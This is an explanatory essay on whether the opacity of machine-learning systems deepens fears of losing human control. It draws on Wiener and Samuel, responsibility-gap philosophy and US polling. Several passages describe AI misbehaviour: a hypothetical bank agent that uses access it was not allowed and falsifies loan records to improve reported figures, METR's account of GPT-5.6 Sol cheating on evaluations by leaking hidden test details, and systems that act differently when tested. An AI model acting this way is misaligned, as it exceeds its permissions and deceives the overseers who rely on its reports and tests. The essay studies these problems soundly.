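# Fear of losing human control to machine-learning systems, and whether their opacity makes it worse

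## What is a pattern-finding machine, and what would it mean to lose control to one?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers build a program by fitting it to examples. To estimate the chance that a borrower will default, for instance, engineers collect the histories of past borrowers, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs roughly match what happened. The resulting program, called a learned model, uses these numbers instead of a rule written by a person. Its outputs can matter a good deal. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) gives examples ranging from a restaurant recommendation to a declined credit card, denied bail, and a donor organ that goes to another patient.

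Many people fear that humans will lose control of decisions like these. Alongside the ordinary ethical questions about a new technology, Müller describes a "more fundamental fear" that AI systems may end the era of human control on the planet. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the programmer Arthur Samuel were already arguing about this fear in 1960. Today it usually comes with a second complaint, that even the builders cannot say how a learned model reaches its outputs. Such a model is called a "black box" because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works.

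People often offer the second complaint as a reason for the fear. This combines a psychological claim, that opacity makes people more afraid, with a claim about risk, that opacity gives them more reason to be afraid. Either could be true without the other, since people can dread a harmless machine and feel calm about a dangerous one. Testing either claim requires knowing what "opacity" and "control" mean, which the example of a bank loan can show.

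### One loan, two ways of deciding it

The bank in this illustration is imaginary, and so are its figures. For years it has used a written scorecard with three weights:

score = 3 × (years in present job) + 1 × (hundreds of dollars left over each month) − 20 × (missed payments in the past two years)

The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with four years in her job, $3,000 left over each month and one missed payment scores 12 + 30 − 20 = 22, so the bank turns her down. She can see that she would have scored 42 and got the loan without the missed payment. She can also dispute the rule by asking whether one missed payment should cancel out six years and eight months of steady work.

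Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a small neural network, which is a learned model that consists of simple units in layers. It takes in 20 figures about each applicant. These go to a layer of 50 units. Every unit multiplies each of the 20 figures by a weight of its own, adds a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

unit output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)

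A second layer of 50 units does the same to the 50 results of the first. A single output unit then combines the second layer's results into a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the chance of default. Engineers call the two middle layers "hidden", which means only that they are neither input nor output. The weights and constants are the adjustable numbers:

- first hidden layer: 20 × 50 weights + 50 constants = 1,050
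- second hidden layer: 50 × 50 weights + 50 constants = 2,550
- output unit: 50 weights + 1 constant = 51
- total: 3,651

Because of the rule about negative totals, a missed payment can count heavily against one kind of applicant and hardly at all against another. Without that rule, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, in effect a scorecard with 20 weights.

At the start the weights are random and the outputs are worthless. The fitting procedure takes a past loan, runs that borrower's 20 figures through the network and compares the output, p, with what happened. A common measure of the error is −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if she repaid. Say the network put the chance of default at 0.20 and the borrower did default. The error is 1.61. Calculus then gives, for each of the 3,651 numbers, the slope of the error, that is, how fast and in which direction the error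 changes as that number changes. The procedure moves every number a short way downhill:

new value = old value − (step size) × (slope of the error)

If the output for that loan rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. The procedure repeats this over many thousands of past loans, usually in small batches and in random order, and goes through the whole set many times.

The bank's staff choose the 20 figures, the past loans, the size of the network and the definition of a default, but they do not choose the patterns the network uses. Müller writes that the programmer "does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used". If the records reflect an old prejudice, the network will probably reproduce it, though the prejudice will not be written in any line of the code.

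A program can be fitted to data and still be easy to read. The bank could use the same procedure to set the three weights on its scorecard, and any applicant could check the resulting learned model by hand.

### Two senses of autonomy

Writers on AI use the word "autonomous" for two different properties, and the loan example illustrates the difference. A system has autonomy in learning when it, rather than a person, determines which patterns it will use. It has autonomy in acting when its output takes effect without a person's approval.

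Autonomy in acting and autonomy in learning can occur separately. If the bank connected the old scorecard to its mail system, refusal letters would go out overnight with no human signature. The scorecard would then act autonomously, but it would have learned nothing on its own, since a person wrote all three weights. If the neural network printed its estimate for a loan officer, who read the file and made up her own mind, the system would have autonomy only in learning. People who fear losing control usually picture a network that has both kinds of autonomy, so that it finds its own patterns and sends its own letters.

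The bank can also take back autonomy in acting more easily than autonomy in learning. It can end autonomy in acting in an afternoon by sending the network's outputs to a person, though that person may not do anything with them. To end autonomy in learning, it would have to give up the network, or at least replace it with something a person could have written.

Some systems go on learning after the bank has approved them. Müller points out that new data and feedback change the patterns a learning system uses, so the network that an inspector examined in January may differ from the one that refuses a loan in June. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that if a system also has authority to rewrite its own program while operating, people may be unable to establish afterwards which code was running.

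### Opaque to whom?

Opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot find out how a system reaches its outputs, so a system can be more opaque to one person than to another. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats it as a property of the relation between a person and a system. He builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a process is opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that bears on what she is entitled to conclude. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that different people need different explanations. An answer that satisfies one person may be useless to another, because a refused applicant wants to know what she could change, a regulator may want to know whether postcode is acting as a proxy for race, and an engineer wants to know why the error rate jumped last month.

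The best-known classification of opacity, from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, sorts it by cause. Hatherley (2023) explains it clearly in *Data over dialogue*, a thesis on AI in medicine. The simplest cause is secrecy, as when a bank has a scorecard and will not show it. Another is a lack of technical skill. Hatherley compares a person with no background in programming who opens up a machine-learning system to a motorist who lifts the bonnet of a car and has no idea what she is looking at. The last cause is the nature of the model. A network fits its outputs by adjusting thousands of numbers together, while people reason with a handful of meaningful factors, and there may be no translation from one to the other that a person could hold in her head.

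That last cause is easy to misdescribe, because nothing in the loan network is hidden. An engineer can print all 3,651 numbers, and a patient clerk could work through one application by hand in about ten hours, doing 3,550 multiplications at ten seconds each. She would get exactly the computer's output but still couldn't explain it in a way the applicant could use. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle but don't in practice from systems that are opaque in principle, and holds that machine learning will often produce the latter. The clerk's case is a reason for some caution about that claim, since she can follow every step and is hindered only by the number of steps and the lack of a summary. Whether a faithful summary exists has to be determined for each model, which researchers in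 the field of interpretability try to do.

Both the finished network and its training can be opaque. The philosopher Anders Søgaard calls these two problems inference opacity and training opacity, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) restates his distinction. Inference opacity means that experts who inspect the model cannot say, in general, why a given input leads to a given output. It arises when a model has more adjustable numbers than short-term memory can hold. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data produced those numbers. It arises because fitting is very sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. If we shuffled the bank's old loans and ran the procedure again, many of the 3,651 numbers would come out different.

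A model's predictions can be easy to follow even when its training is not. A model with only two adjustable numbers is easy to read, but if thousands of loans in random order have each nudged those numbers a little, nobody can say afterwards which loans mattered. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity". It traces learning opacity to features that neural networks share with complex natural systems, such as feedback and sensitivity to starting conditions, and notes that researchers have analysed it much less thoroughly than prediction opacity. Learning opacity hardly matters to a refused applicant, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to know what the next round of fitting will do.

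Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't know the reasons for a decision and whether they could find out. In shallow opacity, only the people affected by the decision don't know. The bank tells the applicant that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons, so the opacity is a choice by the party with the power. In standard or "black box" opacity, the experts don't know the reasons either. Deep opacity has more to do with data than with models. Analysts can establish what today's methods extract from a dataset, but not what a future method might extract or what would emerge if somebody combined the dataset with another one. Müller points to databases that their owners thought safe to publish, until someone found a way to restore the names. The bank's 20 figures per applicant could turn out to reveal an illness, and no expert can rule that out today.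 Deep opacity mainly affects privacy and whether anyone can give informed consent. It also affects control indirectly, since a bank that cannot know what its data could reveal cannot fully know what patterns a network might draw from them.

### What disclosure could cure

The usual political remedy for opacity is to make the owner disclose the code, the numbers and the data. The classifications overlap, and comparing them shows how much of the problem disclosure would address.

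| What stands in the way | Names for it | Would disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner will not tell | Burrell's secrecy; Müller's shallow opacity | Yes, provided the owner also has to look for the reasons |
| The reader lacks the training | Burrell's lack of technical skill | Only if an expert reads on her behalf |
| The model is too large to follow | Burrell's nature of the model; Søgaard's inference opacity; Müller's standard opacity | No, though it gives researchers something to study |
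| Nobody can retrace the fitting | Søgaard's training opacity | Not by itself; a full record would let others repeat the fitting without explaining it |
| Nobody knows what the data may yet reveal | Müller's deep opacity | No, and publishing the data could add to the risk |

COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a real example of the top row. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess if trade-secret protection did not prevent it. A statute could remove that kind of opacity. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method, but it let judges keep using the scores as long as they came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence.

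Rost also adds cases to Burrell's list that the loan network cannot illustrate. The most troubling is a system that detects when someone is testing it and behaves differently. Even an evaluator with full access to such a system might not be able to predict what it will do in use. More broadly, Rost proposes, as a hypothesis for others to check, that opacity changes in kind as systems surpass their overseers. This hypothesis is based on six cases that one author selected and rated alone.

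Explanation and disclosure address different kinds of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that a system with a built-in ability to explain itself could help both readers who lack training and readers who face an alien style of calculation. It regards secrecy as hard to solve and in some cases not worth solving. A bank, for instance, might reasonably say that fraudsters could learn what to fake from a fully public model.

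*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), a legal essay on the authority of AI systems, notes that openness about the principles behind a system can make it easier to scrutinise as a whole without making the reasoning behind a particular output any clearer. For example, an applicant may learn a great deal about how her bank builds networks without learning why it refused her application.

### Control, and three ways of losing it

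Control over a system consists of four powers: to decide what it is for, to foresee roughly what it will do, to notice when it goes wrong, and to stop or correct it. The bank's managers decide that the network will score car loans but not mortgages. They foresee that it will refuse about one applicant in ten, mostly people with heavy debts. In March they notice that defaults among the loans it approved have doubled, so they switch it off and go back to the scorecard. The managers' rough forecast of the refusal rate is useful even if they cannot predict any single decision, and they never had better foresight with human loan officers.

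Opacity weakens the powers to foresee and notice more than the powers to decide and stop, because the first two depend on knowledge and the other two mostly on authority. Rost observes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its architecture, and gives the American Food and Drug Administration a high mark for its ability to correct AI medical devices, largely because it has the legal power to recall them. The agency has authorised more than 1,250 such devices. A good track record can supply some of the knowledge that foreseeing and noticing require, but only about the kinds of case that have already come up.

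A medical example shows how opacity weakens the power to notice errors. Hatherley recounts how Rich Caruana and colleagues built a system to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Because of a statistical misreading of the records, the system classed patients with asthma as low-risk. The team happened to find that error and could have repaired it, but they still chose a readable, rule-based system over a neural network because they had no good way of knowing what other errors of the same kind the network contained.

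People can lose these powers in quite different ways, and arguments about "losing control to AI" often slide from one to another.

Handing over means losing control by choice. Suppose the bank's officers review every output of the network and rarely change one, so the board votes to cut their jobs to save money and use the outputs without review. No one has broken a rule, and the vote may even be sensible. Ten years later, the people who knew how to judge a loan have retired, the scorecard is long out of date, and the board would have nobody to do the work if it wanted to reverse the vote. It still has the formal right to decide, but no longer has the practical means to use it.

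Under nominal oversight, the bank keeps its loan officer and requires her signature on every decision. She gets 200 files in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The screen shows one number per file, and she signs. Opacity makes her position worse because she has no reasoning to check against what she knows. Hatherley quotes the legal scholar Nicholson Price on physicians in the same position, who "can only accept what the algorithm recommends or not". Even an officer with time and evidence of her own may defer to the number, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Officially, the bank has someone whose job is to notice errors, which may be worse than having no one, since nobody else will think to look for them.

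The loan network produces a single number, which can be wrong, unfair or badly out of date, but the network has no means of exceeding its permissions. An AI agent, a system that selects and carries out its own steps with software tools, does. Suppose the bank sets an agent to reduce defaults and allows it to read the customer records but not to change them. The agent gains write access through an account that somebody left open, and relabels overdue loans as current. Nobody approved this, and the managers see an improvement because the reported default rate has fallen.

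## Is a machine that learns harder to control than one that is programmed?

The bank's old scorecard and its new network differ in who set the weights, and Wiener and Samuel argued in 1960 about how much that difference matters. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this made them both useful and dangerous.

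Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the pieces it has won and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and looks for the weights that fit wins better than losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such programs were clearly better than their programmers. He wrote that they therefore escaped from their maker's "completely effective control".

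That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The programmer could no longer foresee the machine's moves, but he still decided that it would play checkers and could still switch it off. Losing at checkers also harms nobody. To argue that surprising moves could lead to disaster, Wiener also had to appeal to the speed of machines and to badly stated goals.

On speed, Wiener conceded that people might in the end understand any machine they could build. His point was that they might do so only after the machine had finished its work, as a driver may react to a wall after hitting it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. The cost of the delay is simple to work out:

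harm done = bad decisions per day × days until someone notices

If a bank's system approves ten bad loans a day, and the fault goes unnoticed until borrowers miss payments 90 working days later, the bank will have made 900 bad loans before anyone thinks of intervening.

Wiener's example of a badly stated goal is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than he can sell. A more serious example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

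Neither premise requires the machine to learn or to be opaque. The scorecard could make 900 bad loans as quickly as the network, and the factory owner might understand every valve in his plant. Wiener separately warned that automation makes designers lose their understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

Learning makes a badly stated goal more dangerous. A programmer writes the steps a machine will follow, so a mistake in the goal can do damage only through those steps. Someone who trains a machine chooses a measure of success and leaves an automatic search to find the steps. If the measure differs from what the trainer wanted, the search may find a way to score well that the trainer would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

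### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who worked at IBM and had built a checkers program that learned, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and insists that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He says anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

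This position may seem strange for Samuel, who had reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules and a list of features that might matter, but not their weights or even whether a given feature should count for or against a move.

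In one learning method, Samuel had two versions of his checkers program play each other. Version A adjusted its weights after every move, while version B kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights. If A lost, Samuel had A's weights changed at random before the next attempt. He also gave the program a "sense of direction" by slightly reducing the value of a position for each move needed to reach it, so that the program would choose a quick win over a slow one. Good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that it still could not outplay the masters.

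Samuel did not see his program as evidence against his position. In the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports Samuel's explanation that the machine beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs to modify their own rules one day and even design other machines, but only after people had worked out how to instruct them, so control would grow with understanding.

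Whether Samuel was right depends on what "put in" means. On a weak reading, every output follows from code, data and a fitting procedure that people supplied. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether those people could have foreseen the output or stopped it in time. On a stronger reading, somebody specified the behaviour, which was false even of the checkers program, since Samuel described the correct weights as "unknown and unspecified". He tried to bridge the two readings with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. He did not choose the weights, but the program derived them under his rules and they served his aim of winning at checkers. Surprise alone therefore doesn't refute him. A good counterexample would be behaviour that follows from the rules people set but defeats their purpose in setting them.

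According to Burck, Samuel allowed for one exception, accepting that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. Researchers were already building devices that automatically strengthened their connections when they gave a right answer. One was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. But Samuel thought that nobody knew enough about the brain's wiring to make a reasonable copy, and that success was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

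The guess still stands, since nobody has copied a brain, but the assumption behind it has held up less well. Today's neural networks are closer to Rosenblatt's device than to Samuel's list of checkers features, and engineers built them without first gaining the understanding that Samuel thought they would need. Capability has grown ahead of understanding, which is roughly what Wiener feared.

Samuel never came to share Wiener's concern. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings. But in the 1952 paper Wiener had said that the machine's dangers were only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities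 and shortcomings", and Samuel thought this was still correct.

### What comes out of recent systems

Recent models provide the kind of counterexample that the checkers program could not. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. The testers do this by setting more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

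GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software, and the estimate varied widely depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

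| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle estimate is vague because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but the test designed to measure this produced estimates that differed more than twentyfold.

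This is Wiener's war game on a small scale, since the model won on points in a way that defeated the purpose of the game. It also looks like a counterexample to Samuel, because people built the model, the tasks and the scoring, yet the model did something the tasks prohibited. A plausible explanation is that training had rewarded passing scores without checking how the model earned them, but METR does not establish this and notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Samuel could fairly reply that people wrote the prompts too, but that reply relies on the weak reading of "put in", which makes his claim true without giving anyone more control.

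METR caught the cheating and is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected cheating would therefore be ambiguous evidence of better control. METR is not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges instances of cheating.

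Training can change how a model behaves in areas that the training never covered. Engineers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular job. If a bank fine-tuned a model on letters that mislead customers about fees, it would expect more misleading letters, but the model might also begin to give harmful answers to questions about medicine or family quarrels. Researchers call this effect, in which narrow fine-tuning produces broad misbehaviour, emergent misalignment.

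Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for its causes in the training process, the original model and the data. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The change on the training examples overlapped moderately or strongly with the change on unrelated test questions, as one would expect if training had altered something the model uses for both. So the broad damage may be hard to separate from learning the task, at least by adjusting the schedule.

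Another of their results is more encouraging. Some questions draw out the broad misbehaviour much more than others, and the internal activity of the original model, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could help to predict which ones. This matters for control because it may be possible to forecast behaviour that nobody specified. But because the misbehaviour is uneven, a tester who tries only a few questions may miss it altogether.

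Samuel is still right that the process starts with people, who choose the data, the objective and the moment of release, and can change each of them. The bank could stop training its model on dishonest letters, and OpenAI could reward a model more for failing honestly than for passing dishonestly. But learning makes the effects of these choices harder to know, so the trainer has to run tests to find out what her choices have produced.

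### Who answers for what a machine has learned?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that it is often unfair to hold people responsible for what learning machines do, even if people make all the important choices. He assumed that we may hold someone responsible only for what she controlled, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions, written or unwritten, divide responsibility between the user and the maker. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because users have not been led to expect explosions.

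Matthias thinks this arrangement fails when a machine continues to learn after the sale. He imagines lifts in an office tower whose software keeps adapting to the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it learns to leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to unlearn the habit. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. One day it leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The building's operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer supplied a sound method and could not have predicted this failure. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but Matthias replies that a statistical assurance does not establish who is responsible when the machine errs.

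Matthias argues that in his other cases, too, no human had enough control to deserve the blame. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. A vehicle on Mars learns to judge terrain from its own camera images and drives into a hole. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

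Matthias also calls neural networks black boxes, but the lift example doesn't depend on opacity. Even if the manufacturer could read and understand every number in the software on the day of the sale, it would not know what next year's passengers would teach the software. Learning can therefore reduce foresight even when a system isn't opaque. The effect is greatest when the system keeps learning in use, but Matthias overstates his case by claiming that machines will have to do this to be useful in practice. The bank could train its network once, freeze the numbers and test the exact version it will use. The network would be less able to adapt, but that might be a good trade-off for loans.

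Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In such a gap, a machine would do something for which blame is fitting, but no human could be blamed. They argue that philosophers have been too quick to find such cases. Sometimes the harm is a true accident, and blame isn't fitting. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk may be for what he does when he can no longer control himself, because he could have stopped drinking earlier. Designers, manufacturers and regulators may be to blame in the same way. They cannot control the machine when it goes wrong, but they decided how to build it and where to allow it.

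The robot dog example supports this reply. The maker could not know that the dog would start to gallop on a particular afternoon, but it did know that the dog would try out new movements in homes with small children, and it could have limited the dog's speed. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. For real accidents, he mentions the familiar remedy of spreading the cost through insurance and taxes, which can compensate a victim even if nobody deserves blame.

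Indirect blame depends on what people should have known, which changes over time. The first engineers to see training on a narrow task spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere may have had a good excuse. Engineers who fine-tune a model today and test it only on the narrow task have a weaker one. A company that lets GPT-5.6 Sol work towards an automatic score, and never checks how it got the score, can hardly claim to be surprised by cheating that both METR and OpenAI have documented. The supposed gap shrinks with each published failure, although there will always be a first case of something new.

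Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate about blame has distracted philosophers from a more practical problem, which they call a control gap. A control gap exists when a machine has the power to cause harm but has neither the sensitivity to moral reasons that ought to go with that power nor an adequate substitute for it. They think people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable. They suggest doing this through human control, safety engineering and social control, or, in the more distant future, by building machines that are moral agents themselves. In the office tower, safety engineering could be as simple as a written rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, overriding the learned program if necessary. The manufacturer still couldn't predict where the lifts will be next Tuesday, but it could promise that, barring a breakdown, nobody will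 be stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour.

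## Are people more afraid of these systems because they cannot see how they work?

A written rule that stranded passengers must be freed after five minutes makes the office lifts safer, but a passenger may still dread using them. She fears the lift if she expects it to harm her, distrusts it if she doubts it will get her to a meeting on time, and refuses it if she takes the stairs instead. Someone who works on the 34th floor may distrust the lift and still ride it every day.

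People's attitudes to AI separate in the same way. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults. Of those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 69% expected it to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, compared with 68% of those who had not used it at all. The heavy users had not refused AI, but they were as pessimistic about privacy as the non-users. Researchers often measure only one of these reactions, so a finding about distrust or refusal may not hold for fear.

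### What people tell pollsters

In the longest-running American survey question on the subject, Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

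OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT just before the rise began. Neural networks did not become harder to interpret during those eight months, so a change in opacity is an unlikely cause. More people may have learned that the networks were opaque, but they also learned what the networks could do, and the Pew question cannot separate the effects of the two.

Other pollsters ask about control directly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults told The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A person can hold this view about what the government should do without being afraid.

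The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closer to measuring fear. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents causing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults earlier that month, also found that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Fear of misuse has little to do with opacity, since a criminal can do damage with a program that everyone understands.

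All these questions put the worry into the respondent's head before measuring it. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, also let people name their own. They surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* gives the reasons these people offered in their own words:

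- 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections
- 18% mentioned damage to accurate information
- 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI
- 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses

About one American adult in ten (17% of 57%) rated the risks as high and brought up control without a prompt, while eight in ten call human control important when a pollster suggests it. Both figures can be true, because people can care about something that isn't the first thing they think of, but the lower one is probably a better guide to what worries people unprompted.

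Pew's example of a worry about control came from a man in his sixties, who wrote that AI would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes" and that society would be too slow to regulate it. Opacity can make outcomes harder to anticipate, but he blamed the speed of the technology and the slowness of governments. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press something similar about AI in general: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Publishing the weights of every model would not give him any more control.

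Pollsters have asked less about understanding. In the 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 73% of adults think it is extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is, including 86% of those with a postgraduate degree and 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma. But knowing what AI is differs from knowing how a system reached a particular output, and people can think such knowledge is important without being afraid because they lack it.

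The jobs people would give to AI offer a better clue. In the same survey, 74% wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% in searching for financial crimes. But about two-thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% wanted it to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. An engineer could build the weather forecaster and the matchmaker from the same kind of neural network and be equally unable to explain either. People who accept the first and reject the second must be reacting to something other than opacity, such as whether they think a machine should be involved in the matter at all.

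### Do people who know more worry less?

If people feared AI because they didn't understand it, we might expect those with more experience of it to fear it less. The Annenberg survey seems at first to support this. In it, 54% of non-users expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users.

Comparing age groups gives the opposite result. Of adults under 30, 89% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of those aged 65 and over. But 47% of the younger group expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of the older group. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 5,119 adults surveyed in February. Those under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and those under 30 were the most likely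 to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally.

Neither comparison shows what causes what. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already dislike it may avoid it. Young adults may be more pessimistic because they have heard more about AI, or because they have whole careers ahead of them. Among young adults, 69% expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of people over 65. Using a chatbot every day also doesn't teach anyone how its network computes an answer, so heavy users may be calmer because of the system's track record even though it is as opaque to them as to anyone else.

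To find out whether opacity causes fear, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to either a system they can follow or one they cannot, keep the systems otherwise identical, and measure fear. Most experiments meet only some of these conditions.

### The judge who seems easier to understand

Judges, recruiters and doctors often make decisions without explaining them. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) examines why people seem to object less to this than to algorithms' unexplained decisions. The researchers suspected that people overestimate how well they understand both kinds of decision-maker, and do so more with humans.

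Three experiments tested this, each with about 400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants in Experiment 1A read about parole decisions in which either a judge or the COMPAS software estimated the risk that a prisoner would reoffend. In Experiment 1B a recruiter or an algorithm assessed job applicants from recorded video interviews, and in Experiment 1C a radiologist or an algorithm looked for osteoarthritis in MRI scans. Each participant read about only one decision-maker and rated how well they understood how it made decisions, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand").

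Half the participants gave this rating immediately. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know a step. Psychologists have long used this method to expose the "illusion of explanatory depth": people who feel sure they know how an everyday device works often lose confidence when they try to explain it. The participants who rated first wrote their explanations afterwards, so that both groups did the same work and neither would give up more often than the other.

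| Decision-maker | Average rating, given straight away | Average rating, given after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (1A) | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Parole algorithm (1A) | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter (1B) | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Interview algorithm (1B) | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist (1C) | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Scan algorithm (1C) | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Before explaining anything, people felt they understood the judge better than the algorithm by 1.39 points. Among those who had tried to explain, the gap was 0.19. It fell from 1.77 to 0.80 for recruiting and from 1.52 to 0.33 for the scans. Across the three decisions, the gap shrank by about 55% to 86%.

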